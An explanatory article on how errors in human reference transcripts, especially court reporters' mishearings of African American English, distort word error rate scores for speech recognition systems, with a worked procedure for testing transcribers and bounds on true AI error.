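# Evaluating AI transcription when the human reference transcripts are biased

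## How transcripts are made and scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. Evaluators usually grade it by comparing its output with a reference transcript, which people have written and the evaluators treat as correct. But people mishear things, and they mishear some dialects more than others. In one experiment, a court reporter heard "That cop partner been got transferred" and wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019). The original sentence is in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans speak. The stressed "been" means that the transfer happened a good while ago, but the transcript loses this meaning because the reporter wrote the word as a man's name.

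An ASR system could make the same mistake, since many AAE speakers pronounce "been" and "Ben" alike. If the reporter's version were the reference, the evaluator would miss that mistake and would count an error against a system that correctly wrote "been". So the reference transcripts contain errors, and more of them for some speakers than for others.

### Court reporters and speech recognition

Court reporters write down, word for word, what people say at trials, hearings and depositions (sessions in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial). Many use a stenotype, a machine that produces words from combinations of keys, to keep up with fast speech. Others repeat the words into a covered microphone, or run a digital recorder and take notes. Reporters' duties include asking speakers to clarify inaudible testimony, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters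 and Simultaneous Captioners* (2025). The transcript becomes the official record, which judges and lawyers later search. To earn the National Court Reporters Association's entry-level certificate, a candidate takes three five-minute dictations and needs 95% accuracy on each, according to NCRA's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)*. The fastest is testimony at 225 words per minute. At that speed, the Kansas Judicial Branch notes, the candidate hears about 1,125 words and may make at most 57 errors. Certification draws mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, as Taylor Jones and Jessica Kalbfeld point out in *Testifying While Black* (2019), so a pass is weak evidence of skill with dialect.

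Older ASR systems had separate components for mapping audio to speech sounds, speech sounds to written characters, and characters to likely words. Newer ones do all of this in a single model, which developers train on huge collections of audio paired with reference transcripts. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, explain that both kinds identify speech sounds and predict the most probable sequence of words to match them. They are therefore more likely to make a mistake when the speaker's actual words are unusual. Harrington and colleagues ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper model, on five-minute recordings of thirteen young British men with West Yorkshire or East Midlands accents. It transcribed "For long time" as "for a long time", which is harmless, but it also transcribed "I were like- just messing about" as "I don't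 like just messing about", which changes the meaning.

Such errors are hard to spot in the transcript. In 69 places, the researchers could not tell what the speaker had said. The software supplied words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Of the software's substitutions, 26.5% changed the meaning but sounded like the original and made sense in context.

### Word error rate

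The standard grade for ASR is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of words missing from the ASR transcript (deletions), I the number of extra words in it (insertions), and N the number of words in the reference. Evaluators first remove differences that do not matter to them. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), for example, put all text in lower case, removed punctuation and changed written-out numbers to digits, so "twenty twenty-five" became "2025". A program then lines up the two transcripts word by word, choosing the pairing that needs the fewest changes.

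Suppose the reference has "She told him to wait by the car" and the ASR system writes "She told them wait by the old car". The alignment looks like this:

| Reference | she | told | him | to | wait | by | the | – | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR** | she | told | them | – | wait | by | the | old | car |
| **Error** | | | S | D | | | | I | |

There is one error of each kind and the reference has eight words, so WER = (1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5%. Because N counts only the words in the reference, the rate can exceed 100%. If a witness says "Yes" and the software writes "Yes I did", there are two insertions and the reference has one word, so the WER is 200%.

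The count is entirely literal. If the reference has "gonna" and the software writes "going to", that is a substitution and an insertion, although nobody has misheard anything. (Whether a transcript should keep every word as spoken or tidy the speech up is a matter of style, and *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) treats it as a source of apparent error in its own right.) The count is equally blind to consequences. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with a four-word reference, "I was at home", and three transcripts that each contain one error:

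| ASR transcript | Error | WER |
|---|---|---|
| I was home | "at" deleted | 25% |
| He was at home | "I" replaced by "he" | 25% |
| I was not at home | "not" inserted | 25% |

The first error is harmless, the second gives the alibi to somebody else, and the third destroys it, yet all three get the same score. Researchers have devised measures meant to capture meaning instead, including SemDist and BERTScore, which convert text into lists of numbers and calculate how close the lists are. Harrington and colleagues object that the results are difficult to interpret and that an error's harm depends largely on context. For example, transcribing "I didn't know that" as "I don't know that" may be trivial in one interview and decisive in another.

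WER nevertheless remains the usual measure. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026, relies on it, even though its makers say earlier comparisons showed that a single metric is inadequate. Harrington and colleagues put the WER of the best systems on that leaderboard at around 4.4%, compared with 20–30% for the leading systems of 2005. As WER falls, errors in the reference matter more. Two or three wrong words per hundred in the reference were a minor problem when software got a quarter of the words wrong, but they could account for a large part of a measured WER of 4.4%.

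### African American English

AAE has its own grammar, which its speakers follow without being taught it. In *Black English for Lawyers*, Walker (2025) notes that "She tall" is a well-formed sentence but "I tall" is not. Usage varies by region and by person. Many speakers also speak Mainstream American English, the variety taught in US schools, and mix the two, sometimes within a sentence. Most of the features below are optional, so a speaker who uses one now may not use it a minute later. A transcriber cannot tell from a speaker's race, or even from the previous sentence, which grammar the next sentence will follow.

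One common feature is dropping "is" or "are", as in "he at work" for "he is at work". Speakers can drop the verb only where a mainstream speaker could shorten it, as in "he's" or "they're", and they don't drop "am" or "was". A transcriber who writes "he is at work" has standardised the sentence, which means keeping its meaning but changing the speaker's words to fit mainstream grammar.

The same tidying distorts the meaning of habitual "be". "He be at work" means that he is usually at work, though he may be at home when the speaker says it. Walker uses a call for help to show why the difference matters. "My son overdosing" reports an emergency, which could justify the police in entering a home immediately. "My son be overdosing" describes something that happens repeatedly, but not necessarily now.

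Stressed "been", as in the testimony about the officer's partner, marks the distant past. "I been did my homework" means that the speaker finished it long ago, and "He been had that shirt on" describes someone who put the shirt on much earlier and is still wearing it. Without the stress, "we been working" means "we have been working". Ordinary spelling does not show stress, so a transcript with every word right, and therefore a WER of zero, can still leave a reader unable to tell which meaning the speaker intended.

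In negative inversion, a negative verb moves to the front of the sentence, as in "Don't nobody never say nothing to them", which means "Nobody ever says anything to them". The negatives reinforce one another rather than cancel out. Here too, meaning can depend on intonation, which the written words don't show. "Don't nobody go over there" may be an order or an observation.

Two words are easy to misread because they resemble mainstream ones. "Tryna" comes from "trying to", but in AAE it can express a wish or intention without any attempt. "I was tryna break in, but I decided against it" most likely describes an abandoned plan, but a reader who takes "tryna" to mean "attempting to" will see a confession to attempted burglary. "Finna", from "fixing to", means "about to". In 2007, a dissenting judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit argued that nobody could tell whether "he finna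 shoot me" referred to the present or the past. Jones and Kalbfeld reply that it can only mean he is about to shoot, since AAE drops "is" but never "was".

Sound patterns also create homophones (words that sound the same) that mainstream listeners do not expect. Many AAE speakers pronounce the vowel in "pen" like the vowel in "pin" before an "n" or "m", so "Ben" sounds like "been". They often shorten groups of consonants at the end of a word, so "missed" may sound like "miss" and listeners cannot hear the past tense. "Death" can sound like "deaf", and "can't" like "can". *Black English for Lawyers* also warns that "don't" can sound very close to "gon'", meaning "going to", which would turn a denial into a prediction. A similar confusion probably explains why a court reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood" and typed "We going to be in this neighborhood". Measured against the speaker's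 six words, the transcript has three substitutions and one insertion, a WER of 67%. That score does not show that the transcript changed a statement about where one man does not usually go into a group's plan to go there.

### Random and systematic reference errors

A reference error is a difference between the reference transcript and what the speaker said. Some of these errors are random, such as when a cough covers a word or a tired transcriber skips a line or mistypes. Over many hours of recordings, random errors affect every group of speakers at about the same rate. Even good transcripts contain some. For the religious radio corpus, a second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human versions differed by 2.57% WER. The software differed from the human reference by 5.14% across the larger set of 599 clips, so some of what looks like machine error there is probably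 human error or a difference in style. We can't tell from these figures whether the transcribers disagreed more about some speakers than others.

Systematic reference errors have a recurring cause and affect one group more than others. A transcriber who does not know stressed "been" will keep getting it wrong, even without ill will, and only the people who use it will have their words changed. Some of the evidence for such errors comes from the Philadelphia experiment, in which court reporters certified at 95% accuracy got 82.9% of the words right in AAE sentences. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality*, found that human transcribers at private services and AI both made more mistakes with Black English than with Standard American English, and that the mistakes often changed or obscured legally relevant meanings. Within the group, errors should be most common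 for the speakers and sentences with the most AAE features.

When an evaluator doubts a reference, collecting more recordings helps keep random errors from making one group's reference worse than another's by chance. It does not reduce systematic errors, because the same transcribers will keep mishearing the same constructions. A reference can also be accurate overall but much less accurate for one group. If 2% of its words are wrong, the error rate could be 2% for everybody, or it could be 1% for the nine-tenths of the words that come from mainstream speakers and 11% for the tenth that comes from AAE speakers (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%). To tell these two cases apart, somebody has to count the transcribers' errors separately for each group, using speech for which the right words are already known.

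## Testing how accurately people transcribe different dialects

Researchers usually check one person's transcript against another's. If neither transcriber knows stressed "been", both may write "Ben", and their agreement will look like accuracy. Adding more transcribers doesn't fully solve this problem. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* compares six versions of the same ten hours of African American English, but such a comparison can show only where the transcripts differ, not which one is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by having speakers read a prepared text aloud. They then know the correct words before anyone starts transcribing, and can count errors without relying on another transcriber.

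Graders of court reporters' exams compare each candidate's transcript with an approved master transcript, according to NCRA's *Online Skills Testing*. The Philadelphia experiment applied the same method to a dialect that the exams leave out.

### The Philadelphia experiment

Jones and Kalbfeld ran the experiment with the lawyer Ryan Hancock and the linguist Robin Clark, and the four published it in the journal *Language* in 2019. They tested 27 working court reporters, a third of Philadelphia's official pool. None had training in AAE, according to Vice's *Court Reporters May Be Writing Down Black People's Testimonies Wrong*.

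The researchers took 83 sentences from real speech, chosen for their AAE grammar. Some had one feature, such as the habitual "be" in "It be that way sometimes". Others combined two or more, such as "where my baby pacifier at?", which leaves out "is" and the possessive "s". Nine native speakers of AAE, four women and five men from West Philadelphia, North Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, each recorded all 83. For each sentence, a court reporter heard a warning tone, then the sentence played twice, then ten seconds of silence. The sentences and voices came in random order, which made it harder to get used to one speaker or construction. The reporter transcribed the sentence and then paraphrased it in "classroom English". Court reporters don't paraphrase as part of their job, but this let the researchers check whether they had understood. The 27 reporters each transcribed all 83 sentences,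 producing 2,241 transcriptions.

The reporters worked in favorable conditions. The recordings were loud, and the reporters said the sound was better than they usually get in court. They also said they had more than enough time, and often spent the last five seconds waiting. Afterwards they could take as long as they liked to correct their work, though *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021) notes that many didn't.

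The table gives the main results. The range and the count of 701 are from the paper, as cited in Accurso's *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony*, and the share of gibberish is from The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words correct, average | 82.9% |
| Words correct, best and worst reporter | 91.2% and 58.4% |
| Sentences correct from start to finish | 59.5% |
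| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 31% (701 of 2,241) |
| Transcriptions that were gibberish | 11% |
| Paraphrases correct | 33% |

The reporters' errors were concentrated in a minority of sentences. They transcribed 59.5% of sentences without error. If each word had the same independent 17.1% chance of being wrong, only about a third of six-word sentences would be error-free (0.829⁶ ≈ 0.32). If the faulty sentences were about as long as the others, roughly 42% of their words were wrong (17.1 / 40.5). We would expect this pattern if a reporter who misses a construction gets the whole clause around it wrong.

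Jones and Kalbfeld give two inconsistent figures for the reporters' paraphrases. They first say the reporters failed to paraphrase accurately 77% of the time, but later say the reporters got 33% right, which would leave 67% wrong. The Linguistic Society of America, which publishes *Language*, also gives 33% correct, and the Inquirer gives 67% wrong. The 77% is almost certainly a mistake for 67%.

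### What the reporters wrote

Some mistakes are nearly harmless because they are so garbled that no reader would think they knew what the witness had said. One reporter heard "Mark sister friend been got married", wrote "Wallets is the friend big", and offered no paraphrase. The transcription has a WER of 100%. Taylor Jones told Vice that some errors did no harm because no one could interpret them.

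A reporter transcribed "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man". The reporter seems to have added the missing "is" and then tried to fit words to the remaining sounds. The result is passable English, but it replaces the man's job with a name. The same reporter paraphrased the sentence as "He's a leery man", which matches neither the recording nor the transcript.

Alger quotes a more worrying error from the paper. The speaker said "He be done gone to bed when I be getting off work", meaning that the man has usually already gone to bed by the time the speaker finishes work. The reporter wrote "He is going to bed when I get off work." Five of the twelve words are wrong or missing, a WER of 42%, yet the transcript reads so smoothly that a lawyer would have no reason to suspect it. It also makes the man's bedtime later, which could decide whether an alibi holds.

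In another of Alger's examples, "He don't be in this neighborhood" became "He don't want to be in this neighborhood." The speaker meant that he isn't usually there, but the transcript implies that he is there and doesn't want to be. The transcript keeps all the speaker's words in order and adds only two, for a WER of 33%.

AAE speakers can use a phrase containing the n-word to mean "I", and several of the sentences included it. Jones and Kalbfeld found that some reporters replaced the word because they were reluctant to write it, not because they had misheard it. These reporters often hadn't understood whom the phrase referred to. One of them wrote "He got home" for a sentence that meant "I got home a long time ago".

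WER is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an error does. Ranking these transcripts by WER would put "Wallets" at the top as the worst error and the neighborhood sentence near the bottom, although only the neighborhood sentence could mislead anyone.

### What counts as correct

Jones and Kalbfeld score each transcribed sentence in two ways, as right or wrong as a whole and by the share of its words that are right. The second score is not necessarily 100% minus the WER, because WER also counts words that the transcriber added. The reporter who inserted "want to" got all six of the speaker's words right, which is 100% if the scorer looks only at those six, but the WER is 33%. So 82.9% of words correct can't safely be converted into a WER of 17.1%. If the researchers left insertions out, the true WER was higher.

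Standardising raises a different problem. A reporter may hear "he workin'" correctly but choose to write "he is working", and a strict scorer would still mark an error. Alger points out that readers of court transcripts expect reporters to "clean up" speech that seems ungrammatical, and that reporters do so by substituting mainstream equivalents. Part of the 17% could therefore come from habit rather than mishearing. Jones and Kalbfeld's summary of their method gives no rule for such cases.

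But the other results limit how much habit can explain. About 40% of the transcriptions contained an error, and 31% of all transcriptions changed who, what, when or where. That means roughly three in four of the faulty transcriptions changed the content of the sentence. Tidying that leaves the meaning alone can account for the remaining quarter at most. (Some tidying does change the meaning, as when "be" becomes "is", and it belongs with the serious errors whatever the reporter's motive.)

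The paraphrases also suggest that the reporters had trouble understanding the speakers, though accurate transcription and comprehension were less closely linked than one might expect. In some cases a reporter wrote every word correctly but paraphrased the sentence wrongly, so a skilled reporter can evidently sometimes write down sounds without understanding them. In a few others, the paraphrase was right and the transcript wrong. A comprehension test is therefore no substitute for a transcription test, and a transcriber who can explain habitual "be" in a quiz may still miss it in a recording.

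### Black and white reporters

About 26% of the reporters, or seven people, were Black. According to all the accounts, the Black reporters did not transcribe significantly more accurately than the others. The Linguistic Society of America adds that age, place of training and years on the job made no difference either.

The accounts mostly agree about understanding too. The Inquirer reports that the Black reporters paraphrased better. Accurso quotes the paper's finding that nonblack reporters were "significantly worse at this task", although neither group understood most of what it heard. The accounts disagree about what kind of mistakes the two groups made. According to the Inquirer, Black reporters made fewer errors of syntax. Jones and Kalbfeld describe weak evidence that Black reporters coped better with the accents but still struggled with the grammar. Both could be true if the Black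 reporters did somewhat better on grammar but still did badly. The emphasis is different, though, and seven people are too few to settle the question.

Seven people are also too few for the lack of a significant difference to show that the groups were equally accurate. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 91%. If they typically differed from the average by about eight points, a real five-point difference between a group of seven and a group of twenty would usually not reach statistical significance.

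Jones had no firm explanation for the result. One possibility was that Black reporters might belong to different social circles from the speakers and so might not use these constructions themselves. Another was stigma, since Black reporters often made a point of telling the researchers that they "don't speak like that". The team also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Black lawyers scored much higher than the rest. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that knowledge of the dialect matters and that race is an unreliable proxy for it. One white court reporter got stressed "been" right every time. An organisation that wants good transcripts of AAE should test its transcribers, because it can't judge their accuracy from their race or experience.

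Alger takes a harsher view of the reporters. Many of them handed in nonsense even though they had unlimited time to fix it, and Alger concludes that they were at best apathetic towards AAE speakers. The reporters' attitudes give this some support, since many assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals. But all of them also said they wanted to improve. And a reporter who typed "Wallets is the friend big" might still not arrive at "been got married" after another hour, because extra time is little use to someone who doesn't know the construction.

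### How far the result reaches

An evaluator might be tempted to take 17% as the error rate of court transcripts of Black witnesses. It isn't. The researchers picked sentences for their dialect features, and real witnesses who speak AAE also say many things that any mainstream speaker might say. Suppose that a fifth of a witness's words come in sentences like the ones in the test, and that the reporter gets 3% of the words wrong in everything else. The overall error rate would be 0.2 × 17.1% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.8%. That would be just short of the 95% standard, and well over half of the errors would sit in a fifth of the testimony. (Both the fifth and the 3% are invented. Nobody should quote the 5.8%.)

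The other differences from real life made the task harder than court in some ways and easier in others. The reporters heard each sentence on its own, in a new voice, with no case or previous answer to give a clue to its meaning. But the room was quiet, nobody interrupted, and they heard every sentence twice. People also tend to speak more clearly when they read aloud than when they answer questions, although they may stress a written "been" differently from one that comes naturally. The overall effect is hard to judge, but the reporters thought the recordings were easier to hear than court testimony.

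A bigger gap in the design is the lack of a comparison group. All nine speakers Jones and Kalbfeld describe spoke AAE, and no one read 83 mainstream sentences to the same 27 reporters under the same conditions. The experiment therefore can't separate errors caused by the dialect from errors caused by transcribing disconnected sentences for a group of linguists. The dialect lowered the reporters' accuracy by 14 percentage points if they would have scored 97% on mainstream sentences, but by seven if they would have scored 90%.

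At least one sentence on the list had mainstream wording, "Did you go to the hospital?" With enough sentences of that kind, read by the same speakers, researchers could separate the effect of accent from the effect of grammar. Jones and colleagues attribute the errors to both, along with accents peculiar to Philadelphia's segregated neighbourhoods. The examples are strong evidence that grammar plays a part, because a reporter who was merely bored would be unlikely to turn "been" into "Ben".

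Alger had treated the experiment as a guide to American courts in general. Nandgaonkar (2021), in *Reaction to: "More Than What Meets the Ear"*, objects that fewer than thirty reporters from a single city "hardly constitute empirical evidence". The objection to using one city is fair, since AAE varies by region and so do reporters' chances of having heard it, but the objection to the number of reporters goes too far. None of the 27 reached 95%. If one in ten of Philadelphia's reporters could reach it on these sentences, a random sample of 27 would miss all of them only about 6% of the time (0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06). The reporters were volunteers and not a random sample, but people who volunteer for a test of their skill are not obviously the worst at it. The failure therefore looks general for that city and those sentences. The small number of speakers is arguably a bigger weakness, since one or two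 unclear speakers among the nine could shift the average a good deal.

### The reporters' reply

The national and Pennsylvania court reporters' associations responded in a letter in the Journal of Court Reporting's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019). They argued that the experiment did not resemble the job. In court, a reporter who can't follow a witness may interrupt, the court may bring in an interpreter, and everyone can consult the live transcript. None of this was available in the test. They also objected to the paraphrasing, because reporters do not and should not interpret testimony.

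The objection to paraphrasing doesn't affect the main result of 82.9%, because the researchers scored the transcripts separately from the paraphrases.

Being able to interrupt matters more, and probably would have improved some of the worst transcripts. A reporter who sees "Wallets is the friend big" on the screen knows something is wrong. But reporters ask for a repeat only when they notice a problem, and "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" makes sense, so whoever wrote it had no reason to interrupt. The live display helps only if someone in the room reads it, knows the dialect and speaks up.

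Reporters may also hesitate to interrupt when they do notice. The associations describe rules that allow it, and Philadelphia's court rules tell reporters to ask, according to The Inquirer. But many reporters told the researchers that they felt discouraged from asking, and Accurso mentions reporters being reprimanded for it. A test in which transcribers could ask for a repeat would show how much difference asking makes, and the number of requests would also be worth reporting.

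### What certification measures

The reporters in the experiment had all passed an exam with at least 95% accuracy. Jones and colleagues give the standard as 95% or 98%, depending on the certifying body. Pennsylvania, the Arkansas Board of Certified Court Reporter Examiners, and NVRA, the association for reporters who repeat testimony into a covered microphone, all require 95%. On Arkansas's slowest dictation, that allows 45 errors in 900 words. Reporters whose words appear on a screen as they type can earn a further certificate, which requires 96% accuracy at 200 words per minute, according to NCRA's *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)*.

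The basic exams generally consist of a literary passage at 180 words per minute, a judge's instructions to a jury at 200, and questions and answers at 225. Candidates for NCRA's certificate then have 75 minutes to transcribe their notes. The exam is a hard test of speed, spelling and legal vocabulary. Only the question-and-answer part resembles witness testimony, and it is in Mainstream American English.

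Kansas allows 57 errors in its fastest dictation, which is 5% of 1,125 words, rounded up. A 98% accuracy requirement would allow 23, rounded the same way. At the average error rate in the Philadelphia experiment, a reporter would make about 192 errors in a dictation of that length. The best of the 27 reporters scored 91.2%, which would fall short of the preliminary score of 92% that NCRA requires before a human grader will review a transcript.

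These comparisons are rough, because exam graders and linguists count different things. *Grading Guidelines For The California Certificate in Realtime Reporting Exam*, from the California reporters' association CalDRA, lists "act" for "acted", a singular for a plural, a wrong name, and a missing full stop as one error each. Exam candidates therefore lose marks for punctuation that a count of correct words would ignore, which makes 95% on the exam harder to reach than 95% of words correct. Candidates also have to keep up with continuous speech for five minutes, while the reporters in the experiment had a rest after every sentence.

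The grading rules count a missing full stop and a changed tense equally, so a candidate can pass with dozens of wrong tenses. This hardly matters with mainstream speakers, because a good reporter seldom mishears their tenses. But tense and timing are what reporters get wrong with AAE speakers. If an exam added AAE recordings but kept these rules, it would fail reporters who make many errors and pass those who make a few serious ones.

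Jones and his co-authors want certification to include the dialects that reporters are likely to hear, and Alger proposes the same 95% standard for AAE. Jones has also helped develop a training course for transcribers. The proposals are reasonable, but the experiment tested reporters only once, so it provides no evidence that training works or that reporters can reach 95%. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a course, using different sentences each time.

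### Comparing dialects directly

Walker's 2026 experiment compared how accurately transcription services handle two dialects, which the Philadelphia experiment did not do. Both human and AI services did worse with Black English. A strange task or careless transcribers can't explain the gap, because the same services did better with the other dialect. Walker notes that courts and lawyers regularly depend on such services, and that hardly anyone outside the companies has checked their accuracy.

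The experiment also extends the evidence beyond court reporters in one city. Walker's summary of the result gives the direction of the gap but not its size, so it can't supply the missing Philadelphia score for mainstream English. Walker says that if the results generalise, many transcripts now in use contain a disproportionate number of legally important mistakes for Black English speakers.

Human transcribers don't always favour one group. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) tested Siri and Google Assistant on people who had learned English as a second language, and the software's accuracy depended on the speaker's first language. Five human experts transcribed one of the same sets of recordings, and their accuracy did not depend on the speaker's first language. This doesn't contradict the findings about AAE, because the five were specialists and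 the study tested foreign accents, where the grammar need not be unfamiliar. It does mean that the same people may produce reference transcripts that are fair to one set of speakers and unfair to another. Whoever is responsible for the transcripts therefore has to test how accurately the transcribers handle each dialect that occurs in them.

### Testing one's own transcribers

An evaluator can run a small version of these experiments in a few weeks. The procedure below, with AAE as the example, uses a known script, as the Philadelphia experiment did. It also adds a comparison between dialects and takes the reporters' objections into account.

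1. **Collect the sentences.** Take 40 or so from real recordings of AAE speakers, similar to the recordings that the transcribers will work on. Ask people who speak the dialect to throw out any that sound wrong. *Black English for Lawyers* lists constructions that outsiders often misunderstand, and its companion website has recordings of them. Then write 40 mainstream sentences of about the same length and difficulty.

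2. **Record them in three sets.** AAE speakers read the AAE sentences and also the mainstream ones. Mainstream speakers read the mainstream sentences. Suppose transcribers get 3% of the words wrong for mainstream speakers, 6% when AAE speakers read the same sentences, and 16% on the AAE sentences. The accent then accounts for about three points and the grammar for about ten more. Use at least ten speakers from each group, so that one unclear voice doesn't decide the result.

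3. **Check the recordings against the script.** People misread, and they slip into their usual way of saying things. Where a speaker has departed from the text, record the sentence again or correct the script. Note separately which instances of "been" carry stress.

4. **Keep the working conditions normal.** If transcribers can usually replay a recording, slow it down or mark a word as unclear, let them do so here. Tell them that test recordings will turn up among their ordinary work, but not which ones they are. Nobody should hear the same sentence twice, so divide the two readings of each mainstream sentence between different transcribers.

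5. **Fix the scoring rules before looking at any transcripts.** Decide whether "going to" is acceptable for "gonna". Count a standardised sentence that keeps its meaning in a column of its own, apart from mishearings. Include inserted words. Then have two AAE speakers, who don't know which transcriber wrote what, mark each transcript that changes who did what, when or where.

6. **Separate the errors that transcribers noticed.** A gap marked "unclear" sends the reader back to the recording. A fluent wrong sentence doesn't. Two transcribers with the same WER may differ greatly in how often they flag their doubts, and the one who flags more is safer to use.

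7. **Calculate the gap for each transcriber.** Subtract each person's error rate on mainstream speakers from the same person's rate on the AAE sentences, and average the differences. This way a generally careless transcriber doesn't distort the comparison. With ten transcribers, an average gap of nine points and a standard deviation of four, the 95% confidence interval runs from about six to twelve points. That interval covers the luck of which transcribers took part. It leaves out the luck of which speakers and sentences the evaluator chose, so the real uncertainty is larger.

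8. **Adjust for how people really talk.** Take a random hour of the recordings that matter and have someone who knows AAE count how many of the words fall in sentences like the test ones. Use that share to weight the two error rates for the AAE speakers, as in the calculation with the invented fifth above. The answer is an estimate of the errors in the actual transcripts, which the raw test score is not.

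A mock hearing is a useful extra test for transcribers who work live, such as court reporters. Someone who speaks AAE plays a witness, answers from a script, and repeats or explains an answer whenever the reporter asks. The evaluator scores the final transcript and counts how many of the misheard sentences the reporter asked about.

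## What a wrong reference does to an AI's score

An evaluator who has tested the transcribers knows roughly how many errors the reference contains, but can't reliably correct the AI's WER by subtracting them. A reference error sometimes counts against the AI and sometimes hides one of its mistakes, so the result could be too high or too low.

Suppose the reference has "Ben" for "been" in the testimony about the officer's partner. Here are four transcripts an AI might produce:

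| AI transcript | Errors counted against the reference | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| That cop partner been got transferred | 1 | 0 |
| That cop partner bin got transferred | 1 | 1 |
| That cop partner Ben got transfer | 1 | 2 |
| That cop partner Ben got transferred | 0 | 1 |

Three transcripts of quite different quality get the same score, and the only one with a perfect score is wrong.

### How far the score can be from the truth

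The errors that WER counts are the edit distance between two texts, as *Beyond Levenshtein* (2024) explains. Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality, as distance on a map does: a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One way to turn the AI's transcript into the speaker's actual words is to turn it into the reference first and then correct the reference. This takes as many edits as the measured errors and the reference errors together, so the AI's true errors cannot exceed that sum. Applying the same inequality to the other two sides of the triangle gives a lower limit:

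|measured errors − reference errors| ≤ true errors ≤ measured errors + reference errors

The formula needs counts, because WER percentages for different references have different denominators. It also assumes the evaluator cleans up all three texts the same way before comparing them.

The figures in the next table are invented, except for the 171 errors per 1,000 words. That was the court reporters' average in Philadelphia, on sentences the researchers had picked for their dialect features.

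| Per 1,000 words | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference errors | 171 | 50 |
| AI errors, as measured | 120 | 60 |
| Fewest true AI errors possible | 51 | 10 |
| Most true AI errors possible | 291 | 110 |

The AI's measured error count is twice as high for AAE speakers as for the other group. The true count could be 29 times as high (291 against 10) or less than half as high (51 against 110), so the evaluator doesn't know which group the AI serves worse.

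Both ends of the AAE range are unlikely. To make only 51 errors, the AI would have to be right, and the reference wrong, in all 120 places where they differ. To make 291, it would have to repeat every one of the reference's 171 errors and add 120 of its own. But the AI must have repeated some of the reference's errors, because a perfect AI would differ from the reference in 171 places and this one differs in only 120.

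*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies bounds of this kind to COMPAS, a score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The records show who was arrested again, but not who committed another offence, and the police may catch some groups more often than others. COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender about 69% of the time when reoffending is measured by arrests. If a further 5% of the white defendants reoffended without being caught, the true figure could be from 63% to 76%. If 12% did, it could be from 51%, barely better than chance, to 84%.

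They also ask how much bias in the records would overturn a given conclusion, and the answer can be very little. Judged by arrest records, COMPAS scores appear to mean the same thing for black and white defendants, but that finding would fail its statistical test if 20 white reoffenders in a single score band had gone uncaught.

The same question has a simple answer for transcripts. The direction of a measured gap is certain if the gap is larger than the two groups' reference error rates added together. In the example the gap is 60 per 1,000 words and the reference errors add up to 221, so the evaluator is nowhere near certainty. If the reference were equally good for both groups, it would need fewer than 30 errors per 1,000 words in each, about the rate at which two people's transcripts of the religious radio clips differed. (This only settles the direction for the recordings in the test.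 Whether other speakers would show the same gap is a matter of sampling.)

### When the AI and the reference make the same mistake

The bounds are wide because they allow for any overlap between the AI's errors and the reference's. A simple model shows what the overlap does. Suppose all errors are substitutions, so that every spoken word has one counterpart in each transcript. Let a be the share of words that the AI gets wrong, r the share that the reference gets wrong, c the share that both get wrong, and m the share for which both have the same wrong word. Every word with an error falls into one of four classes:

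| Who is wrong | Share of words | Does the score count an error? | Did the AI make one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | a − c | Yes | Yes |
| Only the reference | r − c | Yes | No |
| Both, with different words | c − m | Yes | Yes |
| Both, with the same word | m | No | Yes |

Adding up the three classes that the score counts gives

measured error = a + r − c − m

Suppose three AI systems are scored against a reference that has 17% of its words wrong. The first makes no errors. The second gets 10% of words wrong, independently of the reference, so both are wrong on 1.7% of words (10% × 17%), and they never have the same wrong word. The third gets 17% of words wrong. On 12% of all words, it has the same wrong word as the reference, and its other errors fall on words that the reference has right.

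| AI system | a | c | m | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Independent errors | 10% | 1.7% | 0% | 25.3% |
| Mostly shared errors | 17% | 12% | 12% | 10% |

The worst system gets the best score by a wide margin, ahead of a perfect system. An evaluator who chose by WER would buy the system that gets one word in six wrong, and would see nothing odd in the result because 10% is a believable score.

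A worse system ranks above a better one whenever its extra overlap with the reference's errors (c + m) is larger than its extra errors. When the reference has few errors, this overlap is small, so the ranking can reverse only if the systems are already close in accuracy. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets are wrong, but correcting them did not change the ranking of the models. A reversal should therefore be checked for rather than assumed. However, a reference that is wrong 17% of the time for one group can reverse the ranking of systems that are much further apart.

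If the AI and the reference always have the same wrong word when both are wrong, c equals m and the measured error is a + r − 2m. The measured error is then too high if the AI repeats less than half of the reference's errors, too low if it repeats more than half, and correct if it repeats exactly half.

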